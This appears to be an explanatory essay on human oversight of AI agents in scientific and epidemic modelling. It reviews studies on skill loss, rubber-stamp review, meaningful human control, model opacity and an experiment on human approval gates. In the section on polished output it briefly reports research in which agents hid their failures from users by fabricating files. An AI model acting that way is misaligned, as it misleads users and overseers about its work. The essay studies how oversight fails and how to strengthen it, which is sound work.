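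The clearest evidence on learning is a programming experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite, reported in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). In it, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks in Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average, and scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. The group without AI had run into more errors and fixed them unaided, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

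The developers' quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the AI. Four of them left all the coding to it and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own habits, so the gaps in scores may partly reflect differences between the developers themselves. Delegating everything was the fastest approach, at 19.5 minutes compared with 22 to 24 for the high-scoring approaches, which gives a junior modeller with a deadline a strong reason to work that way.

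Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and supported the research, says people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. The assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Newer agents would probably leave people with even less to do, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does.

A much larger trial in schools had a similar result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on the practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI.

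Both trials show people failing to learn something new, which is different from experts forgetting what they know. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provided some evidence on experts in a 2025 study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused part of the decline.

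Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. Likewise, as agents get better at modelling, reviewers will see fewer errors in their normal work and will need more deliberate practice at finding them.

### Polished output

A muddled report or untidy code used to suggest to reviewers that the author had been careless elsewhere too. Google DeepMind acknowledges that writing quality no longer helps funders and reviewers tell good proposals from bad ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers have likewise assumed that code is correct because it passes its tests.

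An agent's report on an epidemic will have a clear chart and tidy code whether or not the agent had a good source for the infectious period. The reviewer therefore has plenty of information, but she can't learn much from the report's polish about whether the method was sound. Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead work on Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole output.

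The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment took a quiz on web programming before they started. In the chatbot group, those who did better on the quiz also built better websites. In the agent group, nearly everyone built a good website regardless of quiz score, so the quality of the websites no longer indicated who understood the subject. Because the students could see their game running as they worked, some felt no desire to look at the changes. A curve that passes neatly through the data could reassure a modeller in the same way. Explanatory comments in the code didn't seem to help either, since students whose code had a higher proportion of comments tended to understand it less.

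Training could make the problem worse. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate their AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, companies may end up training agents to produce more of it. They do not show that this has happened, but they cite research in which agents hid their failures from users, for example by fabricating files.

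### No power, time or reason to refuse

A reviewer may notice that an epidemic model uses the wrong infectious period and still sign off on it because there is no time to correct it. For example, if she receives the model on Wednesday afternoon and the ministry has called a press conference for Thursday, she cannot in practice change the result, even if the rules require her approval before anything is released.

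People also need a reason to spend their time on checking. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, AI cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to less than 15. Participants could have used some of the time they saved to check the AI's code, but screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how they checked it and how they checked their own. Ten admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". The researchers accepted any program that passed their tests, so participants gained nothing by looking further. The experiment did not vary the incentives, so it can't show how much they mattered. But it suggests that a health agency that only gives its reviewers more time may not get more careful reviews.

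In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people are unable to do what the policies ask, since they often follow bad advice and override good advice. Second, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because everyone can say that a human will catch the mistakes. When the human doesn't, the agency and the vendor can blame the staff member who made the final decision.

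*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) describes the position this staff member is in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of an Air France airliner. They show that blame can fall this way, but a few prominent accidents aren't enough to establish how often it does.

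Suppose a country orders too little vaccine because of an AI-built model, and an inquiry finds that the epidemiologist who signed off on it had 26 minutes to review it. The agency that set her workload and the company that sold the AI agent can both blame her. Requiring a named person to answer for every model is supposed to make people careful, but if that person has no real control, the rule gives those who do have control less reason to be careful.

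Green proposes shifting attention from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. A health ministry, for example, would have to find out whether its reviewers can spot a badly chosen infectious period before relying on them to do so.

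### Redesigning the job or reversing the roles

Mitchell and colleagues propose keeping human reviewers and redesigning tools and workplaces around the reviewers' needs. Developers would design tools to prompt thought at the right moments, for instance by asking a reviewer to record her own view before she sees the agent's output. Employers would give reviewers breaks, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and make sure that nobody approves work they stand to gain from. Research on other kinds of automation supports many of these ideas, but some are new, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on people who supervise agents.

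Some users will resist practising without AI, and such practice may be hard to enforce. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred working with the agent even though they recognised that they understood less with it. In the first pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings.

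The redesigned job would also slow the agents down. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. An agent that waited for a full day's review of every model would build five a week instead of 93. The slowdown would be smaller if reviewers saw only the choices that could change a decision. At three such choices per model and an hour per choice, one expert could review about 13 models in a 40-hour week. Somebody would still have to check that the agent was passing on the right choices.

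Mohammad Hosseini, who co-wrote the three duties for scientists who use agents, argues in Newsday that science doesn't need autonomous AI tools. He thinks people should do the science and AI should check and strengthen it, which he calls "AI in the loop". He objects that keeping humans in the loop of an autonomous system makes them an add-on to an activity that ought to be theirs. He also says that people who expect autonomous AI to save money often leave out the ongoing cost of human oversight.

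Having people build the models and AI check them deals with several of the causes at once. A modeller who builds the model herself keeps her skills in use and knows why she made each choice, and boredom doesn't affect an AI checker. This arrangement has already worked in mathematics, where AI found 96 errors in human-written papers on the classification of finite simple groups. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports an experiment in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Empathic communication is very different from epidemic modelling, but the result suggests that people can learn a lot from AI if they do the work themselves.

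The main drawback of the reversal is that science would lose much of what agents can add. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is a single case, chosen by the company that makes Co-Scientist, but under a strict version of Hosseini's rule nobody would have tried those two drugs. Automation bias could also return if a modeller dropped a correct assumption because the AI checker flagged it.

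Whether people can build the models themselves depends largely on how many they need. A ministry planning next year's vaccinations needs one good model, which people can build. A laboratory that wants to compare hundreds of possible mechanisms would have to give up most of the project if people had to build every model.

### Whether weak oversight is better than none

Many people would argue that a tired reviewer who catches one error in five is still better than no reviewer, and the experiments partly support this view. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study found two-thirds of the errors in code they had never seen, in about four minutes. Even the least experienced radiologists resisted one wrong suggestion in five. A one-in-five chance of catching a mistake is very valuable when that mistake could leave a country ten million immunisations short.

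The reply holds only if the review is added to other safeguards. Suppose that 10 of an agency's models are flawed and a separate testing team catches 6 of them. If a reviewer then catches half of the remaining 4, only 2 get through. But if the agency drops the testing team because a person now signs off every model, the reviewer catches half of 10 and 5 get through, one more than with the testing team alone. The false sense of security that Green describes is so damaging because it can lead an agency to drop its other safeguards.

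A reviewer can also make things worse by overruling an agent that was right, like the epidemiologist in the earlier example, who chose between model structures less accurately than the agent did. Reviewing also takes attention that she could use for other work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

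Another reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions for the user to authorise, which is much harder to follow. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Some adaptation seems possible, since a few of Shen and Tamkin's developers used AI heavily and still learned the library. But many others developed habits that taught them little, so organisations can't count on people to adapt well without help.

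### Signs that oversight has become a formality

An organisation can look for evidence that its reviewers have stopped reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several measures, but warn that these are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game them. Some signs have innocent explanations, such as reviewers rejecting fewer models because the agent has improved. Planting known errors in the agent's work helps to show whether reviewers are still checking it, although Bainbridge cautioned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

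With those cautions, the following are reasons to suspect that a sign-off has become a formality:

- Reviewers spend less and less time on each model but approve the same share of them.
- They spend no longer on a complicated model than on a simple one.
- They disagree with the agent less often than they used to, although tests show that it has not become more accurate.
- They ask for no extra evidence when more depends on the result.
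- They miss errors that somebody has planted.
- They cannot say which assumption the result depends on most.
- The organisation announces results, or commits itself to a date, before the reviewer has seen the model.
- Nobody can remember the last time a reviewer stopped or changed anything.

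## Whether scientists can control a model they cannot fully follow

Suppose a health agency gives its reviewer a week for one model, rewards her for finding faults and lets her stop publication. She may still be unable to follow how the model gets its results, because it is a neural network or an agent wrote thousands of lines of code for it overnight. The positions described so far begin to differ here. People who would judge a model by its measured reliability don't need her to follow it if good tests show that it works, while those who think science exists for human understanding need someone in the field to be able to follow it.

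### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners agreed that people should stay in control of lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what control meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They point out that someone can be in the loop without being in control, for example if her job is to push a button whenever a light goes on. Control also does not require being present at the moment of action, since a well-informed commander might control a weapon she deployed hours earlier.

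They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and people must be able to verify that it does. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system that tracks the right property gives the right answer in a wide range of circumstances, including new ones.

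The tracing condition requires at least one person among the designers and users to understand what the system can do and what its effects may be. She must also understand that others may hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one is in control because none of them meets the whole condition. The same could easily happen in modelling if an agent's developers know that it tends to copy disease parameters from textbooks but assume that users check them, while the epidemiologist who signs off on the model assumes that the agent has already checked them.

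### Tracking and tracing in science

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapts both conditions to scientific models, instruments and methods. Tracking now means that a model responds to the standards its scientific community accepts and that scientists can establish this. Tracing means that at least one scientist can follow how the model works in the terms of their own discipline.

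His example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which laboratories use to copy a stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, short primers attach to them, an enzyme builds the new copies, and the laboratory detects the product. Biologists can track a PCR by making sure that each step meets their community's current standards. They can trace it if at least one of them can explain, by the same standards, how the steps led to the outcome.

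According to Ratti, control comes in degrees and grows as a model meets the two conditions more fully. He offers no scale, so he leaves open whether a model that is easy to track but hard to trace is under more control than one that is hard to track but easy to trace. He also says that control does not guarantee success. If a three-equation epidemic model uses the wrong infectious period, advice based on it will be wrong even if an epidemiologist can follow every line, though following it gives her a better chance of spotting the error.

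Ratti is interested in knowledge, so he leaves out the part of tracing that concerns accountability. The developers who understand the agent's tendency to copy from textbooks might satisfy his version even though nobody has accepted responsibility for the result. A health agency would need both understanding and accountability.

### Humphreys' argument

Paul Humphreys doubted that people could keep this kind of control. The argument below starts from his 2009 paper, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, and adds later steps about neural networks as Ratti reconstructs them.

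1. Computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Telescopes had already taken over some of the work of the eye, but computers take over much more. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

2. While people and machines share the work, people keep control by translating what the machine does into their own field's terms. This is easy when each part of a model stands for something, as γ stands for the recovery rate in the SIR model.

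3. A neural network builds its own internal representations. People choose its general design, but training fills in the details. Many nodes may combine to represent one feature, and each node may help to represent many features. Some of those features may match no concept that scientists have.

4. A process is epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the ones that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys thinks that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

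5. The translation therefore fails. In Ratti's terms, scientists can't establish which standards the network responds to, and they can't follow how it reaches its results.

Much depends on which elements are relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may consider a step in a proof essential while another finds it too trivial to mention. For a decision about ordering vaccines, the infectious period is clearly relevant, but the millionth addition in the program is relevant only if the computer got it wrong. An epidemiologist may know what the decision depends on despite knowing almost nothing of what the computer did.

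Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque in Humphreys' sense too. A modeller may be unable to say why she suspected that a disease had a latent period, but her colleagues can test the idea without knowing how she reached it. They can test an agent's ideas in the same way. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) contrasts today's agents, whose reasoning is largely inaccessible, with DENDRAL, an early AI system for science that showed every step of its reasoning. Losing that access matters because a reviewer may never learn which alternatives an agent rejected. But she can still open the model it wrote and look for patient studies that support a 5-day infectious period.

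### Ratti's replies

Ratti argues that opacity removes control only for some scientific goals. In cancer genomics, the best-performing machine-learning models have so many features that biologists cannot use them to explain which molecules act on which. Biologists therefore lose control when their goal is to explain a cancer, because they cannot tell whether the model meets their standards for explanations. They can still control a model used to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements.

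This reply is convincing where such measurements exist, but less convincing for projections that nobody can compare with an outcome, as in the school-closure example. The modeller then has to judge whether the model represents contacts and infection correctly. That is close to seeking an explanation, the goal for which Ratti concedes that scientists lose control.

He also replies that a network's internal representations are only one part of a machine-learning system. People define the problem, choose and clean the data, select a design and decide how to measure performance. Even a standard measure leaves room for judgment. Suppose a network warns of outbreaks. Its precision P is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall R is the share of real outbreaks it catches. A common score combines them:

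F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. Suppose a high-precision network has 90% precision and 60% recall, and a high-recall network has 60% precision and 90% recall. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, the high-recall network scores 0.82 and the high-precision one 0.64, and with β = 0.5 those scores are swapped. Whoever sets β decides how bad a missed outbreak is compared with a false alarm, and can do so without knowing how the network works internally.

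Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, from studying how researchers use machine learning. They hold that the displacement of humans comes in degrees and that people choose how much of it to allow. They add that humans must do more than be present; they also have to reflect on their design choices. Researchers who build on a network that somebody else trained accept that person's design choices by proxy.

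Both replies assume that people make the design choices, and AI agents weaken that assumption. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that make thousands of decisions without human involvement. Agents such as EpiAgent already build and test epidemic models, and the agent in the Italian vaccination study interpreted its own results. These examples count against Styger and colleagues' claim that machine learning cannot take over the creation, testing and interpretation of its own outputs. People can still decide how much to delegate, but an epidemiologist who lets an agent define the problem, pick the data and set β has given up the choices that, in Ratti's argument, keep her in control.

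### How the tools change the aims

Ratti thinks that machine learning limits scientists even when they make the choices. He calls this the "normativity" of machine-learning-based science, meaning that a method works properly only if its users accept certain norms about good science. Molecular biologists traditionally want to explain mechanisms. Neural networks are good at prediction and classification, so biologists who use them come under pressure to value those aims more. The models then meet the community's standards, but the tool has influenced which standards count. Ratti therefore concludes that human control over machine-learning-based science can only be partial. He adds that all scientific methods probably have some effect of this kind.

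Some suggestive evidence comes from ecology. In *What Artificial Intelligence Cannot Replace in Ecology?*, Rodrigues da Conceição used text mining to sort 11,749 publications into topics. The topic covering statistical models, inference, uncertainty and assumptions was the largest, at 13.2%, but its share had fallen steadily over the last ten years. Automated detection in images and sound recordings had grown. A falling share doesn't prove that ecologists care less about inference, since the number of papers on the topic could still have risen. The study also can't show that AI tools caused the change.

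AI-assisted modelling could shift aims in the same way. Agents can automatically score how well a model fits the data, but judging whether its mechanism is right takes an expert and perhaps a laboratory. After several years of working with agents, a group may come to treat a good fit as the goal of modelling without deciding to. Reviewing individual models would not reveal this change, because each model would meet the group's standard at the time.

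### Opacity from length and opacity from the kind of model

Humphreys describes simulations as too fast and too complex for anyone to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is not the obstacle. Every calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a programmer can examine the code and logs afterwards. Size is a much bigger problem, because checking a large program line by line could take longer than a human lifetime.

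Creel separates three things a person might know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware.

A person can have any one of these without the others. In a large simulation written by people, the structure is hard to know mainly because the program is long and was added to bit by bit. Creel calls this opacity accidental, since a smaller program of the same type would be easier to understand. In a neural network, a patient person could trace the response of every node and still not know what the network has learned to do.

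A program can be too long to test fully, as well as too long to read. Each independent yes-or-no branch doubles the number of routes through the program, so 100 branches give 2^100 routes, or about 10^30, more than any computer could test. Testing a sample of the routes may not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports Symons and Horner's argument that ordinary statistics cannot describe how errors are distributed in software, because one conditional statement can change everything that follows.

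Good design can greatly reduce the problem. If the same program consists of ten separate parts with ten branches each, testing every route through each part takes 10 × 2^10, or 10,240, tests, plus checks that the parts work together. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* blames the opacity of simulations on developers who neglect good software engineering, and denies that human limitations make it unavoidable. That seems right for much simulation code, but better software engineering would not reveal what a trained network's weights represent.

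### Three products of AI-assisted modelling

An agent might hand over a short declarative file, as in the MorpheusAI benchmark, that states the parts of a model and leaves the computing to an established simulator. It might instead hand over thousands of lines of simulation code, or a neural network trained to approximate a slow simulator's results much faster.

| Product | What scientists can track | What they can trace, and who can do it | What helps most |
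|---|---|---|---|
| Short declarative file | Each assumption, against the literature and data | A biologist can trace the assumptions without reading code | Switching off one process at a time and rerunning |
| Thousands of lines of generated code | Outputs, against known solutions, data and a second program | A programmer can trace any one part, but perhaps not the whole in the time available | Separate, tested parts, or a shorter statement of the model |
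| Neural network imitating a simulator | Outputs, against the simulator | A machine-learning specialist can trace the training data and the arithmetic, but perhaps not the reason for an answer | Running the decisive cases on the simulator itself |

The declarative file gives people the most control, but even a file that a biologist understands completely can produce a result she can't explain. Humphreys points out that simulations of many interacting individuals often produce large-scale patterns that appear only when the program runs. If simulated cells form stripes, the biologist has to experiment on the model to find out why. She also depends on somebody else having checked the simulator.

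Comparing two versions of generated code can reveal errors that reading it misses. Creel describes cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey who implemented the same calculation in two standard software packages. When the results differed, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. An agency could likewise have a second team, or a different AI system, write the same epidemic model independently. The comparison would catch coding errors but not an assumption that both versions shared. Somebody has to find such assumptions in the code, and an AI agent could help by listing each assumption with its location.

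Scientists can check the imitating network against as many correct answers as they can compute, which is unusual. But the check is only as good as the range of cases it covers. Suppose every training run used an infectious period of 5 days. The network could then learn to calculate the share of people to immunise from the growth rate alone, just as the wolf detector learned to rely on snow. It would pass any test drawn from similar runs. But for a disease that grows at 0.1 a day and has an infectious period of 10 days, it would answer 33% where the simulator would give 50%. Anyone could predict this failure from the list of training runs, without understanding the network's weights. Even a perfect imitation would reproduce any false assumptions in the simulator.

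### Understanding a model one did not build

A scientist who receives any of these products from an agent has to understand something she did not make. DePasquale's *Models at the speed of thought*, in The Transmitter, discusses this problem in theoretical neuroscience, where agents can now turn a description of a model into working code in days instead of months. DePasquale welcomes the speed but argues that building a model piece by piece "forces understanding", because vague ideas fail when the modeller tries to write them down. The risk of missing that understanding is greatest for trainees, who may never learn to notice when their ideas are vague.

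Of the seven neuroscientists who respond in the article, one warns that AI-written code may seem to test the modeller's idea while containing errors or hidden assumptions that aren't visible in the output. This commentator would accept a model from any source if the process ends in something a person can understand and verify on its own, such as an equation that captures the core idea. Another values being able to create a display with adjustable controls in seconds, because much progress comes from playing with a model until one sees what it is doing. These are the opinions of experienced researchers, and the article does not test either method.

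The vaccine example shows how the two suggestions could work together. An epidemiologist with 3,000 lines of generated code could vary the infectious period and see how the recommended vaccine order changes. She could then compare the results with the short formula R0 = 1 + r/γ, but only because she already knows it. If the formula reproduces the results closely, she knows which assumption matters most and can defend the result without the code. If it doesn't, she knows to look for something else in the program that is affecting the answer.

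### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement between Humphreys and Ratti is about what counts as control, and better evidence cannot resolve that part. Humphreys could accept that scientists can check a network's classification of tumours and still insist that nobody knows what the network represents.

Humphreys' strongest claim is that human nature makes some processes impossible to know. That claim would be false for a particular network if researchers learned to translate its internal workings into their field's terms and used the translation to predict failures that ordinary tests had missed. A plausible explanation without such predictions would not be enough to refute the claim.

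An experiment could also measure how much tracing adds to tracking. Researchers would give epidemiologists models of all three types, some with planted faults, such as a network trained on a single infectious period. Half the epidemiologists could open the models and see how an agent had built them, while the rest could only run them and compare the outputs with data. Both groups would say where each model was safe to use, and the researchers would then test the model on new cases, including diseases unlike those in the training runs. If both groups did equally well, agencies would have little reason on safety grounds to prefer models that people can follow. If the group with access did better, the size of the gap would help agencies decide how much accuracy or speed to give up for such models. Heidari and Mohseni would want somebody to be able to follow the models in either case, because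 they value understanding for its own sake.

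## Whether human checkpoints make AI-assisted modelling more reliable

People can test whether checkpoints work, even if they disagree about what control means, by having an AI system do the same kind of research with and without them and counting the bad results. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) did this with 280 studies in economics and health in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. In the main comparison, 72% of the studies had a critical failure when the AI system worked without stopping, compared with 16% when people had to approve its work at three gates and fixed code handled the data and statistics.

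These were statistical analyses of existing datasets, not mechanistic models. But economists have to choose assumptions that the data cannot fully test, as epidemiologists do when they choose an infectious period.

### The 280-run experiment

The system, called HLER, divides a study among agents that inspect the data, propose questions, plan the analysis, draft a paper and review it. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does the reasoning. It does not prepare the data or calculate the estimates, because fixed scripts do that. The work also stops at three decision gates, where a person decides

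- which research question to pursue;
- whether the identification strategy is sound, meaning the argument that a comparison reveals cause and effect; and
- whether to publish.

The person chooses the question before seeing any estimates and approves the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates. Zhu and colleagues compare this to preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance so they can't adjust it to get a result they like.

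In the other arm of the experiment, the same language model had the same prompts for the shared reasoning tasks, but it also wrote its own code for the data and estimates, and nobody stopped it between stages. Each arm carried out 25 studies on each of four datasets, for a total of 200 runs. The remaining 80 runs tested the gates and the fixed code separately.

Three experts in economics or quantitative social science scored every run, and the majority decided. They judged whether the available data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text matched the results and cited real sources.

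| Share of runs | With gates and fixed code | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification | 65% | 31% |
| Consistent report | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

The experts also recorded the most serious problem in each failed run. Invented references and facts were the main problem in 21 runs without gates and fixed code, and in three runs with them. Misinterpreted results fell from 18 runs to three, infeasible questions from 17 to four, and identification failures from 15 to five.

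The improvement was largest on a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, probably the dataset that the language model had the least training data about. Zhu and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they roughly estimated the model's familiarity with each dataset from the number of search results in PubMed, a database of medical research.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures with gates and fixed code | Failures with neither |
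|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 12% | 64% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 16% | 72% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 20% | 64% |
| Qing-dynasty registers (Liaoning) | 2 | 16% | 88% |

The pattern is suggestive, but it depends mostly on one unusual dataset. Among the other three, the retirement study has the fewest search results and showed the smallest improvement, the opposite of what a familiarity effect would produce. PubMed result counts are also a poor measure of how much a model has learned about a historical source.

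One study shows how the parts of HLER worked together. It tested whether a health insurance scheme for rural China had affected inflammation by comparing rural people, whom the scheme covered, with urban people. This comparison works only if inflammation in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. The fixed code checked the years before the scheme began and found that the trends had clearly differed. HLER's early drafts played this down, and its AI reviewers took several rounds to treat it as a reason not to publish. The person at the publication gate then refused to approve the study.

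### What counted as a failure

Zhu and colleagues scored that refusal as a success. They counted a run as a failure only if the system approved or passed on research with a critical defect, so a flawed study stopped at a gate did not count. The arm without gates had no way to stop a study, so it could not avoid failures this way.

The identification strategy was not credible in 35 of the 100 runs with gates, but only 16 of those runs counted as failures. The scoring rule probably explains the difference. At least 19 runs had an identification problem but did not count as failures, presumably because somebody withheld approval. If every flawed study counted, the failure rate with gates would be at least 35%. That is still about half the rate without gates, but a much smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

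Both ways of counting are useful. A health ministry cares most about whether bad studies reach it, so it can count a stopped one as a success. A laboratory also cares how many sound studies it gets. Gatekeepers could reach a failure rate of zero by rejecting everything, so the laboratory needs to know how often they rejected good work. Zhu and colleagues do not report this, or the total number of studies the gatekeepers stopped. If they stopped at least 19, they approved at most 81. The 16 flawed studies would then make up about one in five or more of those approved, and a minister who received an approved study would still have good reason to ask questions about it.

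The experts were not supposed to know which arm a run came from, but some records from the arm with gates ended with a written refusal to publish, which would have made the arm obvious.

It is also unclear who made the decisions at the gates. Zhu and colleagues refer to a human principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, but don't say how many people took this role, what they knew about each dataset or whether they belonged to the research team. They also mention "gate-specific approval agents" that ran only in the arm with gates, so an AI system may have helped with the decisions. People could have faced up to 420 gate decisions across the main experiment and the 80 additional runs. Nobody measured how long they spent on each decision, what they looked at or whether two reviewers would have agreed. The experiment therefore can't show whether a busy health agency would get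 similar results from its own reviewers.

### Gates and fixed code separately

The main comparison does not isolate the effect of the gates, because the arm with gates also had fixed code. In the 80 additional runs, Zhu and colleagues tested gates alone, fixed code alone, both, and neither on the nutrition and retirement datasets, with 20 runs for each condition.

| Failure rate | Human gates | No human gates |
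|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code reduced failures more than gates did, although the paper's title is about human attention. Fixed code reduced failures by 35 percentage points without gates and by 25 points with them. Gates reduced failures by 25 points without fixed code and by 15 points with it.

The evidence for fixed code is also stronger. Across gated and ungated runs together, 11 of 40 runs failed with fixed code and 23 of 40 failed without it. If fixed code had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance a little more than 1% of the time. With gates, 13 of 40 runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them. If the gates had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The scoring rule also favours the gates, since every flawed study they stop is credited to them.

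Zhu and colleagues see tentative signs that gates and fixed code complement each other, because removing both raised the failure rate by 50 points, while removing each alone raised it by 15 and 25, or 40 in total. But if the two were complements, gates would help more when the code was fixed, and they helped less. This fits better with the idea that gates and fixed code catch some of the same problems. However, the 10-point difference amounts to only two runs out of 20, which is too little evidence to base a laboratory's design on either interpretation.

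It is also unclear how fixed code helped, because in the main experiment the experts blamed data processing or execution for only one of the 72 failures in the arm where the AI wrote its own code. AI-written code may have produced results that the language model then misreported, which the experts would have classed as an interpretation problem. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

Some of the gains may not require a person. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested an earlier version of the system by changing what the AI knew when it proposed research questions. When the AI had a summary of the dataset's variables, gaps and statistical patterns, 69 of its 79 questions (87%) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) when it had only the dataset's name and a broad topic. These rates are close to those in the later experiment, although here the researchers judged all the AI's questions, not just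 the ones a person had selected. An agency could get a similar benefit by making an agent read a description of the data before it proposes a model.

### How much attention a gate should get

Gates take up researchers' time, so Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for how much of it they deserve. At each stage of a study, a researcher can spend her attention on a gate for that stage or on general oversight of the whole project. In their model, general oversight raises the quality of the work, while attention at the gate reduces the burden of coordinating the AI's candidate outputs. If λ is the share of her attention that goes to the gate, the quality Q of the work at that stage satisfies

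log Q = log Q₀ + ψZ(1 − λ) − χ n e^(−ψA λ)

where

- Q₀ is the quality of the AI's output before oversight;
- n is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates, such as alternative model structures;
- χ describes how the candidates vary, with a low value meaning that a few are far better than the rest and a high value that they are all of similar quality;
- ψA is how productive her attention is at the gate; and
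- ψZ is how productive it is in general oversight.

Moving a little more attention to the gate reduces the coordination burden but gives up some general oversight. The best share is the one at which the gain equals the loss:

χ n ψA e^(−ψA λ) = ψZ

Solving this for λ gives the formula, in which log is the natural logarithm:

λ* = (1/ψA) log(χ n ψA / ψZ)

For example, if χ = 2, ψA = 3 and ψZ = 10, the quantity inside the logarithm is 0.6n. With one candidate output, log 0.6 is negative, so the researcher should not have a gate. With five candidates, λ* is (log 3)/3, or 0.37, so she should spend 37% of her attention at the gate. With 20 candidates, λ* is (log 12)/3, or 0.83. With 34 or more, she should spend all of her attention there, according to the formula.

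Under the formula, full automation is therefore better than gates when there are few candidates and general oversight works well enough, so people who would use measured reliability to decide where gates belong could accept it.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats ψA as fixed, which assumes that the researcher's attention is as good at the twentieth candidate as at the first. The evidence on approval fatigue suggests that it gets worse. If tiredness reduced ψA from 3 to 2 when she had 20 candidates to consider, the formula would allocate all of her attention to the gate instead of 83%. If tiredness reduced ψA to 0.25, the formula would remove the gate. Neither result includes giving her fewer candidates or a break. The formula also covers only one stage at a time, although three stages that each needed 83% of a researcher's attention would together need two and a half researchers.

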